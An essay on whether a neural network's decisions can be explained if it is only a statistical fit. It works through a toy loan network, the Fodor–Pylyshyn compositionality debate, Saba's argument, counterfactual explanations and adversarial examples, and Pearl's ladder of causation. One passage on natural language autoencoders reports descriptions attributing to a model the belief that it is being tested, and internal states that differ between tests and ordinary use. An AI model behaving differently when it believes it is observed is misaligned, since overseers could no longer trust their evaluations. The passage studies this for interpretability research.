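# Can the Decisions of a Neural Network Be Explained if the Network Is Only a Statistical Fit?

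## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple sums. A training procedure sets the numbers inside it by reducing its error on examples, so nobody writes down how it should decide. A model made this way is a statistical fit. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences among the matters that AI systems now help decide. People affected by such decisions tend to ask why they were made.

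Writers disagree about whether a neural network's decisions can be explained if the network is only a statistical fit. Some hold that such a network contains nothing that could serve as a reason, because it has no parts with fixed meanings and no model of causes. Others reply that it is a mechanism like any other, or that human explanation is closer to pattern recognition than people suppose. They disagree partly about networks and partly about the word "explain", which people use to ask for several different things.

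### How a network comes by its numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry sorts the units of a network into input units, output units and the hidden units between them. A hidden unit is a number that the network computes, and its value on a given input is its activation. To compute the activation, the network multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

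An invented loan network shows the whole process at a size that fits on paper. Its inputs are income x1 and debt x2, both in units of £10,000. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 2)

score = 2·h1 − h2

The lender approves at a score of 2 or more. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £15,000, the inputs are x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.5. That gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, so the score is 1 and the lender refuses. If the applicant had an income of £35,000 and the same debt, h1 would be 1 and the score would be 2, so the lender would approve.

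In a real network, training finds the weights. They start at random values. For each example, the training procedure compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the two closer. It typically repeats this for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Suppose that partway through training the weight on h1 is 1.5 instead of 2, and the next example is an applicant with x1 = 3.5, x2 = 1.5 and a desired score of 2. Here h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the network outputs 1.5 and its squared error is 0.25. Raising the weight on h1 lowers that error at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.6, and if the other weights don't change, the squared error on this example drops to 0.16. The weight on h2 doesn't change, because h2 was zero and had no effect on the score.

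Nothing in this procedure refers to affordability. A reader can name the hidden units afterwards. h1 is the income left after subtracting debt and a further £10,000, and h2 is debt above £20,000. But training would have kept any weights that gave an equally low error, whether or not the resulting units could be named. The units of larger networks are seldom so easy to name. The encyclopedia gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. It distinguished consonants from vowels by two patterns of activation across all its hidden units, rather than by a single unit for each.

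Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, deny that the phrase "only a statistical fit" picks out a special kind of object. They take as their axiom that machine-learned models differ from the classical models of physics only in size, since both are functions with parameters fixed by measurement. Newton's law of gravitation also contains a fitted constant, but Newton supplied the form of the law and left one number to be measured, whereas training a network also determines most of what plays the part of the form. Gambhir and colleagues accept that classical models feel different for such reasons, but they treat this as a difference in how far people can read a model and connect it with what they know. If they are right, anyone who calls a network "only" a statistical fit must justify the "only".

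### How a symbolic system decides

A symbolic system is a program that works by applying explicit rules to expressions built from parts with assigned meanings. For loans to people with debts of at most £20,000, it might contain three rules: the margin is income minus debt; if the margin is below £20,000, refuse; otherwise, approve. Given the expressions "income = 30,000" and "debt = 15,000", the program applies the first rule and adds "margin = 15,000". This meets the second rule's condition, so the program outputs a refusal.

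The program can print the rules it applied, and early explanation facilities did roughly this. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reproduces an example from the literature on such systems, in which a tax cut is appropriate because its preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, are both currently met.

For every applicant with a debt of £20,000 or less, these three rules and the loan network reach the same decision. They differ in where their steps came from and in whether an author gave their parts meanings beforehand.

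### Three things that "explain the decision" can ask for

The refused applicant who asks "why did I not get the loan?" may want to know how the network computed the refusal. The answer is an outside explanation, one that people or tools produce by examining the network. For the loan network, this explanation fits on one line: h1 was 0.5, h2 was 0, and twice 0.5 is less than 2. For a network with millions of interdependent values, it would fill volumes, so researchers usually offer a simpler model that approximates the network. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to scientific models and warn that most are at best reliable locally and misleading globally. In the loan network, for example, the score equals 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 2 exactly for applicants close to the refused one. For someone with an income of £50,000 and a debt of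 £30,000, that formula gives 2, an approval, but the network gives 1, a refusal, because h2 is no longer zero at that level of debt.

The applicant might instead receive a self-explanation, an account of the decision that the system itself outputs. The loan network outputs only a score, but a lender could add a second output and train it to imitate the reasons that human loan officers wrote on past refusals. For this applicant it might produce "your debt is above the safe limit". A loan officer could sensibly write that, but it would be false here because the penalty for high debt in this computation was zero. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar system from a 2017 experiment, in which one program played the video game Frogger while a second, trained on what human players said about their own moves, produced commentary on the first.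 Grimsley classes the commentary as an account of how the move could possibly have come about. When the stakes are high, Grimsley asks for an account of how it actually did.

Finally, the applicant may be asking which facts about borrowers make the refusal right, that is, whether people with this income and this debt do fail to repay, and why. The network's arithmetic does not contain the answer, even if the answer explains why the arithmetic works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) separates "model understanding" from "phenomenon understanding" for this reason. Gambhir and colleagues similarly distinguish "interpretability", the ability to follow a model's inner workings, from "explainability", the ability to connect those workings with knowledge of the domain. They add that explainability always requires some interpretability. The separation also holds in the other direction,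 since Phillips and colleagues point out that an account of how a system reached its output can be correct whether the output was right or wrong.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing these requests. A critic notes that the loan network contains no account of why people default, and concludes without justification that nobody can say how it reached its score. A defender traces every multiplication and claims to have explained the refusal, but the applicant wanted to know why anyone should lend or refuse on that basis.

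Readers can mistake text that a network produced for a record of how it computed. A recent example involves natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 with an announcement about turning the thoughts of its Claude models into text. One copy of a language model converts an internal activation into a short English description. A second copy converts the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a close match shows only that the text carries enough information to pick out the activation. The text could still misdescribe what the activation does. In one application, the descriptions attribute to the model a belief that it is being tested. Experiments support the claim that some internal state differs between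 tests and ordinary use, but a state that tracks the formatting of benchmark questions would produce the same results. Anthropic reads the descriptions for broad themes and seeks confirmation by other methods before relying on them.

### Four senses of "meaningful"

Calls for "meaningful" explanations run together four qualities, and an explanation can have any one of them without the rest.

An explanation can be faithful, meaning true of the computation that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, the power to convince people. They regard a convincing but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but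 in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the program will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet the highlights are false every time. So neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the computation leaves something out and would fail a strict standard.

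Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "meaningful" if the person who receives it can understand it, so whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of starlight that bends as it passes the sun. The field equations of general relativity may help a physicist understand the bending and mean nothing to a layperson, though they are equally correct for both.

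A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received one on £45,000. In the loan network, an income of £35,000 would have been enough. So would cutting debt from £15,000 to £10,000, or combining £2,500 more income with £2,500 less debt. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the circumstances and often prefer to give several counterfactuals. They want to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires disclosing the system's internal logic.

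The counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. An applicant who borrows another £5,000 to move to a job that pays £5,000 more reapplies with x1 = 3.5 and x2 = 2, scores 1 again and gets a second refusal. The counterfactual was still true, because it described only how the network responds to its inputs, not how a person's debt changes when their income goes up.

The remaining quality is justifying the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which adds why the decision is right and just. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) instead distinguishes factual, normative, actionable and institutional explanations, the last of which identify who approved a judgment and who supervises it. It argues that providing one kind does not provide the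 others. On this view, a list of how much each input contributed to the score does not legally or ethically justify the refusal. Lenders' legal obligations are a separate question, which a statute does not settle simply by using the word "meaningful".

For the refused applicant, "h1 was 0.5 and h2 was 0" is faithful but useless to most people. "Your debt is above the safe limit" is easy to understand but wrong. "You would have got the loan with £35,000" is true and practical, but it gives no reason to think the threshold is fair. A study showing that borrowers with this margin often fall into arrears might help to justify the refusal, even if the network reached its score in some other way.

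### What philosophers count as an explanation

Philosophers of science have mostly addressed the narrower question of why things happen, and have set aside the sense of "explain" that means "justify". Four of their accounts of explanation are relevant here.

On Carl Hempel's covering-law account, we explain an event by deriving it from particular circumstances and at least one law of nature. On Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's unification account, we explain phenomena by deriving many different ones from a few patterns of argument.

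The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes two later accounts. Causal-interventionists explain an outcome by citing a relationship that specifies how the outcome would differ under an intervention. To intervene is to set a quantity to a chosen value from outside, rather than observe the value it has. Mechanists explain an outcome by identifying the parts of a system and showing how their organised interactions produce it.

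These accounts treat the refusal differently. The network's formula and the applicant's figures together entail a score of 1, but a formula that holds for one lender's software is not a law of nature, so Hempel's condition is not met unless deeper laws underlie the formula. An interventionist can explain the computation more easily, because setting h1 to 1 by hand while leaving h2 alone raises the score to 2. To explain why borrowers default, the same interventionist would need to know how raising a borrower's income affects repayments, which is an intervention on households and not on hidden units. So even under a single account of explanation, the network's computation can be explained when the world it was trained on is not yet explained.

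### Four answers

One view is that a decision can be explained only if the states behind it consist of parts with fixed meanings, combined according to rules, and that a fitted network has no such states.

One definition ties explanation to knowledge of causes, which a fit to observed examples does not by itself provide. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates this limit with a ladder that goes from observing, to intervening, to imagining what would have happened under different conditions.

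The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks explaining is a kind of classification, in which a case activates a prototype. A prototype is the typical pattern of activation around which a trained network groups cases of one kind. *Theories of Explanation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the underlying idea that explanation is the activation of patterns in a neural network as one side of an open debate in cognitive science.

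The last view treats the trained network as a mechanism to take apart. It guides mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by finding its internal parts and testing what they do. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They concede that the project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn.

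## The view that explanation needs parts with fixed meanings

This view draws on an argument about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network like those "connectionist" researchers were then building could not produce thinking, because thoughts have parts that combine and the states of such a network do not. Later writers used this argument against the possibility of explaining a network's decisions.

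### Symbols that contain other symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a symbolic system, which they call classical, that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, the machine writes "P". The expression "A&B" contains the expression "A" as a part, and its meaning depends on what "A" and "B" mean and how they are joined, a property called compositionality. The second machine, which is connectionist, has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". It reaches the same conclusion, but no part of the "A&B" node stands for A. Only the label has parts, and changing it would not affect how the machine runs.

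Likewise, calling h1 "the income left after debt" does not change the loan network's output. The symbolic loan program, however, does depend on its symbols. If its first rule produced "surplus = 15,000" instead of "margin = 15,000", the rule that requires a margin would not apply.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that classicists and connectionists both assign meanings to internal states, and that connectionists assign them to nodes or groups of nodes. In their view, such a network lacks a way to combine these meanings.

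One of their main reasons for thinking that thoughts are built by combining parts is systematicity, which means that anyone who can think a given thought can also think closely related ones. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, we should expect this, because both thoughts use the same symbols. If each thought has its own node instead, a network could easily have one node and lack the other.

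The connectionist Paul Smolensky held that network representations do have parts. He described a concept as a distributed representation, a pattern over many units that each stand for a small feature, so the pattern for "cup" might include a feature for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that having a handle may belong to the definition of a cup without being part of the symbol, just as the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor". They added that a set of features does not specify who does what. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six features also fit the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally.

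Smolensky represents roles differently, using tensor products. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his 1990 model among several proposed answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In a tensor product, each thing and each role has its own list of numbers. The network multiplies every number for a thing by every number for its role, which gives a grid of products for each pair, and then adds the grids together.

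In an invented example, John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). John as lover gives 1, 1, 2, 2, and Mary as loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Their sum, 4, −2, 3, 1, represents "John loves Mary", while "Mary loves John" gives 4, 2, 3, −1. The lover in "John loves Mary" can be found by multiplying each pair of numbers by the lover's (1, 1), adding, and halving the result. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. The same steps with (1, −1) give 3 and 1, which is Mary. The parts can therefore be recovered exactly, although each of the four numbers depends on both John and Mary.

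By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard this still falls short. The sum does not contain (1, 2) the way the sentence contains the word "John", so somebody has to calculate (1, 2). In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) argue that Smolensky's solution does not work. According to Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, meaning necessity by natural law. If it is a law that minds are systematic, a theory of the mind has to explain why they must be, and showing that someone can build one systematic network isn't enough. Hadley doubts that any existing connectionist model would pass this test.

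Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists avoided representing structure, since connectionists had tried many times to do so. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* finds a fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but maintains that the counterexamples of Smolensky and others do not refute their conclusion.

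The outcome matters less to someone who wants a decision explained than to a psychologist. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and a network that explains it by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that networks can implement symbolic systems. If a lender's network did so, it would have the parts with fixed meanings that this view requires, and it would not matter to the lender that psychology had gained nothing new. The lender would also need to know only whether this network is systematic, not whether every network must be.

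### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, arrive at a demand for meaning by a different route. They begin with counterfactual explanations, such as the statement that the refused applicant would have got the loan on an income of £35,000. To find one, a program searches for the input x' that

minimises d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y' ≠ y

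Here x is the actual input, f is the network, y is its decision, y' is a different decision and d measures distance. For the refused applicant, x is (3, 1.5), y is a refusal and y' is an approval. If d adds up the sizes of the changes, the extra income, an equal cut in debt and a mixture of the two are all at a distance of 0.5. If d is the straight-line distance, the even mixture is closest, at about 0.35.

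The same formula defines an adversarial example, a tiny change to an input that makes a network misclassify it, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied these since 2014, mostly in images. To see how such a small change can have a large effect, suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and a photograph of a building needs 50 more points to count as a car. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the direction of its weight adds the 50 points, and nobody would see the difference.

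The same calculation that explains a loan refusal also produces a picture of a building that a network classifies as a car for no visible reason. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, noticed this similarity and thought the distance measure was partly responsible for the lack of a visible reason. Work on adversarial examples mostly used measures that spread a small change over many pixels. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the absolute changes, each scaled by how much that input usually varies, because this tends to alter only a few inputs.

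Browne and Swift agree that a short list of changes is easier to take in, but they cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was enough, in most cases, to move an image into at least one wrong class. A change can't involve fewer inputs than that, and people could see it, but it did not help them understand the classification.

Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images lie outside the space of real images and so do not describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift reply that people can make such images on purpose. Some still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

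Browne and Swift say the difference lies in what the altered numbers stand for. Applicants know what income is, and a lender might reasonably consider it, but the redness of one pixel is not a reason for calling something a building. The formula does not distinguish the two cases, because pixel values and facts about a borrower are both entered as lists of numbers. A quantity can be meaningful without being a legitimate basis for a decision. If changing an applicant's race would have changed the decision, that explains the refusal and gives grounds for overturning it. Browne and Swift conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics".

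Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ even mathematically. An input is an adversarial example only if the network misclassifies it, whereas the network may classify a counterfactual correctly. If a classifier of handwritten digits were perfect, the formula could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly call a 9. This would be a counterfactual, but the classifier could have no adversarial examples. Freiesleben thinks that the formula mostly yields errors on images because the training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a short step into another class usually ends at an input unlike any the network was trained on.

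Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different decision, while an attacker needs only a close one. If a program found an approved application that differed from the refused one in income and, unnecessarily, in gender, the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender had played a part.

The test of correctness is easier to apply to digits than to loans, because a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Browne and Swift go too far when they maintain that there is no independent truth against which to check a prediction that a bank acts on, since whether an applicant would repay is a fact about the applicant. Freiesleben's example of an attack on a lender avoids the difficulty because the applicant gets the loan by lying, claiming two more pets than she has.

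Freiesleben's other objection amends Browne and Swift's account more than it refutes it. Some programs produce understandable counterfactuals for images without assigning meaning to hidden units. For handwritten digits, they can show that a classifier relies on the line at the lower left to tell a six from a five. A group of pixels can form this line even though no single pixel means "lower-left line", and people understand the change because they recognise the line. Freiesleben accepts that the difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example is semantic.

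### Saba's argument

Browne and Swift hope to extend such explanations to images by finding out what hidden units mean. In their imagined example, a network labels a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". They say the field should concede defeat if researchers cannot find such meanings.

In a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba recommends conceding at once. His argument has three premises:

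1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality.
3. Compositionality in deep neural networks is irreversible.

Saba therefore concludes that nobody can explain a deep neural network. He credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Composition is invertible if one can recover the components from the compound. Saba needs invertibility because he regards explanation as "inference in reverse", retracing the steps that led to a decision. He supposes that neuron 41435 has only two inputs and points out that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give 0.87, so one cannot tell from the number alone which combination produced it.

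**Is composition in networks irreversible?** Someone explaining a decision can use the input as well as the hidden unit's value. The loan network's weights are fixed after training, and the lender has the application form, so the lender can retrace how the refused applicant's h1 came to be 0.5. The value 0.5 alone does not identify the applicant, since an income of 4 and a debt of 2.5 give the same h1, and an income of 2.5 and a debt of 1 give the same values for both hidden units. Symbolic arithmetic loses information in the same way. A sum of 7 may have come from 3 + 4 or from 5 + 2, and a program that keeps only the 7 has lost the parts. Saba calls the decomposition "undecidable", a term for problems that no procedure can solve in every case. But this problem has many solutions, and a record of the input identifies the right one.

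Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, says that explanation requires either an invertible computation or a stored structure such as an abstract syntax tree, which shows how an expression was put together. He thinks that networks have neither. But the tree he draws has a neuron's inputs and weights at the ends of its branches, and one could draw a similar tree for every step of any network. Training software routinely records these steps to work out how to adjust each weight.

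For many language models, even the literal claim of irreversibility is false. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the transformer, the design behind current language models. They proved that if its components are smooth enough and training starts from random weights, then with probability one the trained model gives different prompts different internal states. They also compared 100,000 prompts, in about 5 billion pairs, on six models and found no two with the same state.

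They also wrote a program that recovers the prompt. It tries candidates for the first token, a word or piece of a word, until one reproduces the observed activations, then does the same for the next token. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model, in 28 seconds on average. The program needs the activations at every position in a layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, notes that under these conditions there is one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

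The theorem does not cover the function in Saba's example, which is not smooth because it replaces negative numbers with zero. The loan network uses the same function and does merge some applicants. More importantly, recovering an input does not explain what the network did with it. A lender who reconstructed the whole application form from the hidden units would still not know what any hidden unit meant.

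Fodor and Pylyshyn are poor support for Saba's premise that semantics requires invertible composition. They define a classical system by symbols that contain other symbols, meanings that depend on the parts, and operations that respond to form. None of these conditions requires that the components be recoverable from the result. "3 + 4" and "5 + 2" are model cases of compositional meaning, and both stand for 7. One can take apart either expression, but one cannot tell from the number 7 which numbers were added. Fodor and Pylyshyn also grant that a connectionist node can have a meaning without having meaningful parts, which Saba's premise rules out.

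Whether explanation requires semantics depends on what the explanation is for. "h1 was 0.5 and h2 was 0" is a faithful account of the refusal whether or not anyone has named h1. A one-pixel counterfactual also accurately describes how a classifier behaves, and an engineer could learn from it that the classifier is fragile, but an ordinary viewer would not recognise it as a reason. The premise that explanation requires semantics is therefore plausible for explanations that people can connect with what they know of the subject, but false for accounts of the computation. It also leaves open where the meaning has to be. When the inputs are income and debt, Browne and Swift accept a counterfactual as an explanation without knowing what the hidden units mean. Saba objects that this leaves the algorithm's workings unexplained, but a network can supply a record of those workings.

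The word "semantics" also changes meaning between the premises. For Browne and Swift, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with whiskers, and the concept can have blurred edges. Saba requires structured symbols. Semantics in Browne and Swift's sense does not need invertible composition, and they give no reason to think that every explanation needs semantics in Saba's sense.

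Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, reaches Saba's conclusion by a shorter argument, claiming that a network detects only quantitative relationships among numbers and so cannot explain its decisions in terms that mean anything to people. This argument is too broad, because it would also rule out explanations from the symbolic loan program. The computer that runs that program also handles only numbers, and its states stand for incomes and debts because of how the program uses them.

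### Saba on language models

In his 2023 paper, Saba applies the argument to large language models. He describes their knowledge of language as buried in billions of weights, "none of which is meaningful on its own". He also reports tests in which a model drew wrong conclusions from ordinary sentences. In one, a newspaper on a table was also said to have fired a columnist, and the model concluded that the physical newspaper had done the firing. Some of his marking is open to question. For example, he counts it as an error that the model took "informed" to modify "talk" in "a very informed talk", on the grounds that the speaker was informed.

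Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, reports similar failures in every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, which did best. For example, the models' answers allowed "Madrid" to replace "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about Maria's beliefs, which changed the sentence to say that Maria thinks Madrid was not always Madrid. The tests covered only models from 2024, and in any case they show whether a model's answers are right, not whether anyone can explain how the model reached them.

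Both papers concede that language models grasp syntax and a good deal of semantics. This is hard to reconcile with the blog post's claim that a network would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn a pattern as simple as "person likes thing".

Saba would replace the models' internal lists of numbers with lists of weighted words that people can read. For "book", one list holds properties such as "popular" and "educational", another holds things people do to books, such as reading and writing, and each entry has a weight such as 0.9. To fill the lists, he asks an existing language model to complete sentences like "Everyone likes to read a [blank] book". People could inspect a system built from these lists, but the lists would not explain the language model used to fill them.

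### Meaning in the hidden units

Even without the claims about invertibility, Saba shares with Browne and Swift the demand that hidden units mean something, at least where the inputs are pixels or characters. They disagree about whether networks can meet this demand. Saba holds that a hidden unit cannot on its own stand for anything people can grasp. In Saba's view, a group of units may together stand for a cat's whiskers, but the contributions of the individual units are lost when the network combines them. Browne and Swift treat the question as empirical, and in 2020 they found the results mixed because researchers had identified one unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball and another that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

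Adversarial examples make Browne and Swift's standard harder to meet. If an invisible change to the pixels switches the network's label from "building" to "car", it must do so by changing activations inside the network. The hubcap neuron might then reach 0.87 with no hubcap in the picture. So a correlation found in ordinary photographs is weak evidence of what a neuron stands for, and researchers would need to check it on altered images too.

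A correlation also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. Browne and Swift's imagined report makes a claim about this by stating what the label would have been at a different activation. Researchers can test the claim by setting neuron 41435 to 0.87 and checking the label. This test works even though infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced the same activation.

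## The view that explanation needs knowledge of causes

Setting neuron 41435 to 0.87 to see whether the label changes is an intervention. Its effect cannot be determined from any record of the neuron's ordinary activity. Judea Pearl, who developed a general theory of interventions, thinks that explaining an event requires a causal model, a description of what produces what from which one can derive the effects of interventions. In 2018 he argued that networks fitted to observations lack such a model.

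### The three rungs

Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, the rungs of his ladder:

- **Association**, P(y|x), is the probability of y given that we observe x. A doctor who asks what a symptom says about a disease is asking about an association.
- **Intervention**, P(y|do(x)), is the probability of y if someone sets x. An example is "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?"
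- **Counterfactuals**, P(y_x | x′, y′), give the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"

Pearl puts the question "Why?" on the top rung of his ladder of causation. Someone who says that the aspirin stopped the headache is comparing what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin. Civil courts make the same comparison when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

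Anyone who can answer the questions on one rung can answer those on the rungs below, but not those above. For example, a shop's records show how much customers bought when prices were high. But the shop may have raised prices only when demand was strong, so the owner can't tell from the records alone what would happen if the shop doubled its prices tomorrow.

### One survey and several causal models

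Suppose a survey asks people whether they have savings (X = 1) and whether they pay their bills on time (Y = 1). Half say yes to each question, and 80% give the same answer to both. So 80% of the people with savings pay on time, or P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8.

A charity wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone savings. If savings cause people to pay on time, 80% would then do so, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.8. If instead paying on time causes people to have savings, because they avoid late fees, the gift would not affect how people pay, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5. The survey results are the same in both cases, so the charity can't learn which is true from a network fitted to them, however large the survey or the network.

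A steady job could also cause both. Suppose half of people have one. Of these, 89% have savings and 89% pay on time, compared with 11% of everyone else, and within each group savings and payment are unrelated. This produces the same survey results again, apart from rounding. Most people with savings have a steady job, so their rate of paying on time is 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.8. If the charity gave everyone savings, only half of the people with savings would have a steady job, and the rate would be 0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pearl's formula for such cases is

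P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y|X, z) P(z)

where z is whether a person has a steady job. A survey that also asked about jobs could measure everything on the right-hand side, and Pearl thinks deep learning is very good at estimating such quantities. But the formula is correct only if jobs are the only thing that affects both savings and payment, and if payment doesn't affect savings. Pearl points out that the data can neither confirm nor refute these assumptions.

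Similarly, experimental results can't always answer questions on the top rung. Suppose the charity gives savings to a random half of a group, and 80% of the recipients and 20% of the others pay on time. Two different models predict exactly these results. In the first, 60% of people pay on time only if they have savings, 20% always do and 20% never do. In the second, 80% pay on time only if they have savings, and the other 20% do so only if they have none, because money makes them careless.

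Ana had no savings and paid late. In the second model, she would certainly have paid on time if she had had savings. In the first, the probability is 0.75, because she belongs either to the 60% whose payment depends on savings or to the 20% who never pay on time. No experiment can settle which answer is right, because nobody can observe Ana in the same month both with and without savings.

### Curve fitting

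Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes Pearl's remark that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". In the same interview he said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

Some researchers objected that deep learning does more than fit a curve, since it also tries to avoid overfitting, or learning accidental features of the examples. Pearl replied that a system stays on the lowest rung whatever property of the observed data it optimises, as long as it does so without reference to anything outside the data. Even if a network predicted the answers of new survey respondents as well as anyone could, this would not show whether savings cause people to pay on time.

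Pearl concluded that systems based only on statistics cannot reason about actions, experiments or explanations. On this view, a lender could use a network fitted to the survey to learn that people without savings often pay late, but not to learn that Ana paid late because she had no savings.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Reading an association as a cause can be dangerous. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for similar patients without it. A program that learned rules had found the same pattern in the 1990s, in a project to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which could safely go home. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well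 that they died less often than patients without asthma.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Of 100 patients with asthma, 90 go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 10 receive ordinary care, where 20% die, so 6.5% die overall. Of 100 patients without asthma, 10 go to intensive care, where 4% die, and 90 receive ordinary care, where 10% die, so 9.4% die overall. The patients with asthma die at a higher rate under each kind of care but at a lower rate overall. If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, 20% of those with asthma and 10% of the rest would die if everyone received ordinary care.

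"The model rated this patient's risk as lower because she has asthma" is a faithful explanation of the prediction. One could test it by changing the asthma entry to "no" and checking whether the predicted risk rises. The prediction may also be accurate, as long as hospitals keep treating such patients the same way. But asthma does not protect this patient, and a doctor who believed it did might send her home.

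Doctors could read Caruana and colleagues' model, so they could notice and correct the mistake. The researchers in the 1990s had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what other such patterns it had learned.

### Text that contains causal claims

In January 2023, Pearl still denied in *Causal Inference (CI)* that fitting data could ever make a machine capable of causal inference. He had earlier defined "deep understanding" as the ability to answer questions on all three rungs.

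Pearl revised this view later that year. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still on the lowest rung. He said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. No number of survey answers can show whether savings cause people to pay on time, but an article about the effects of late fees might.

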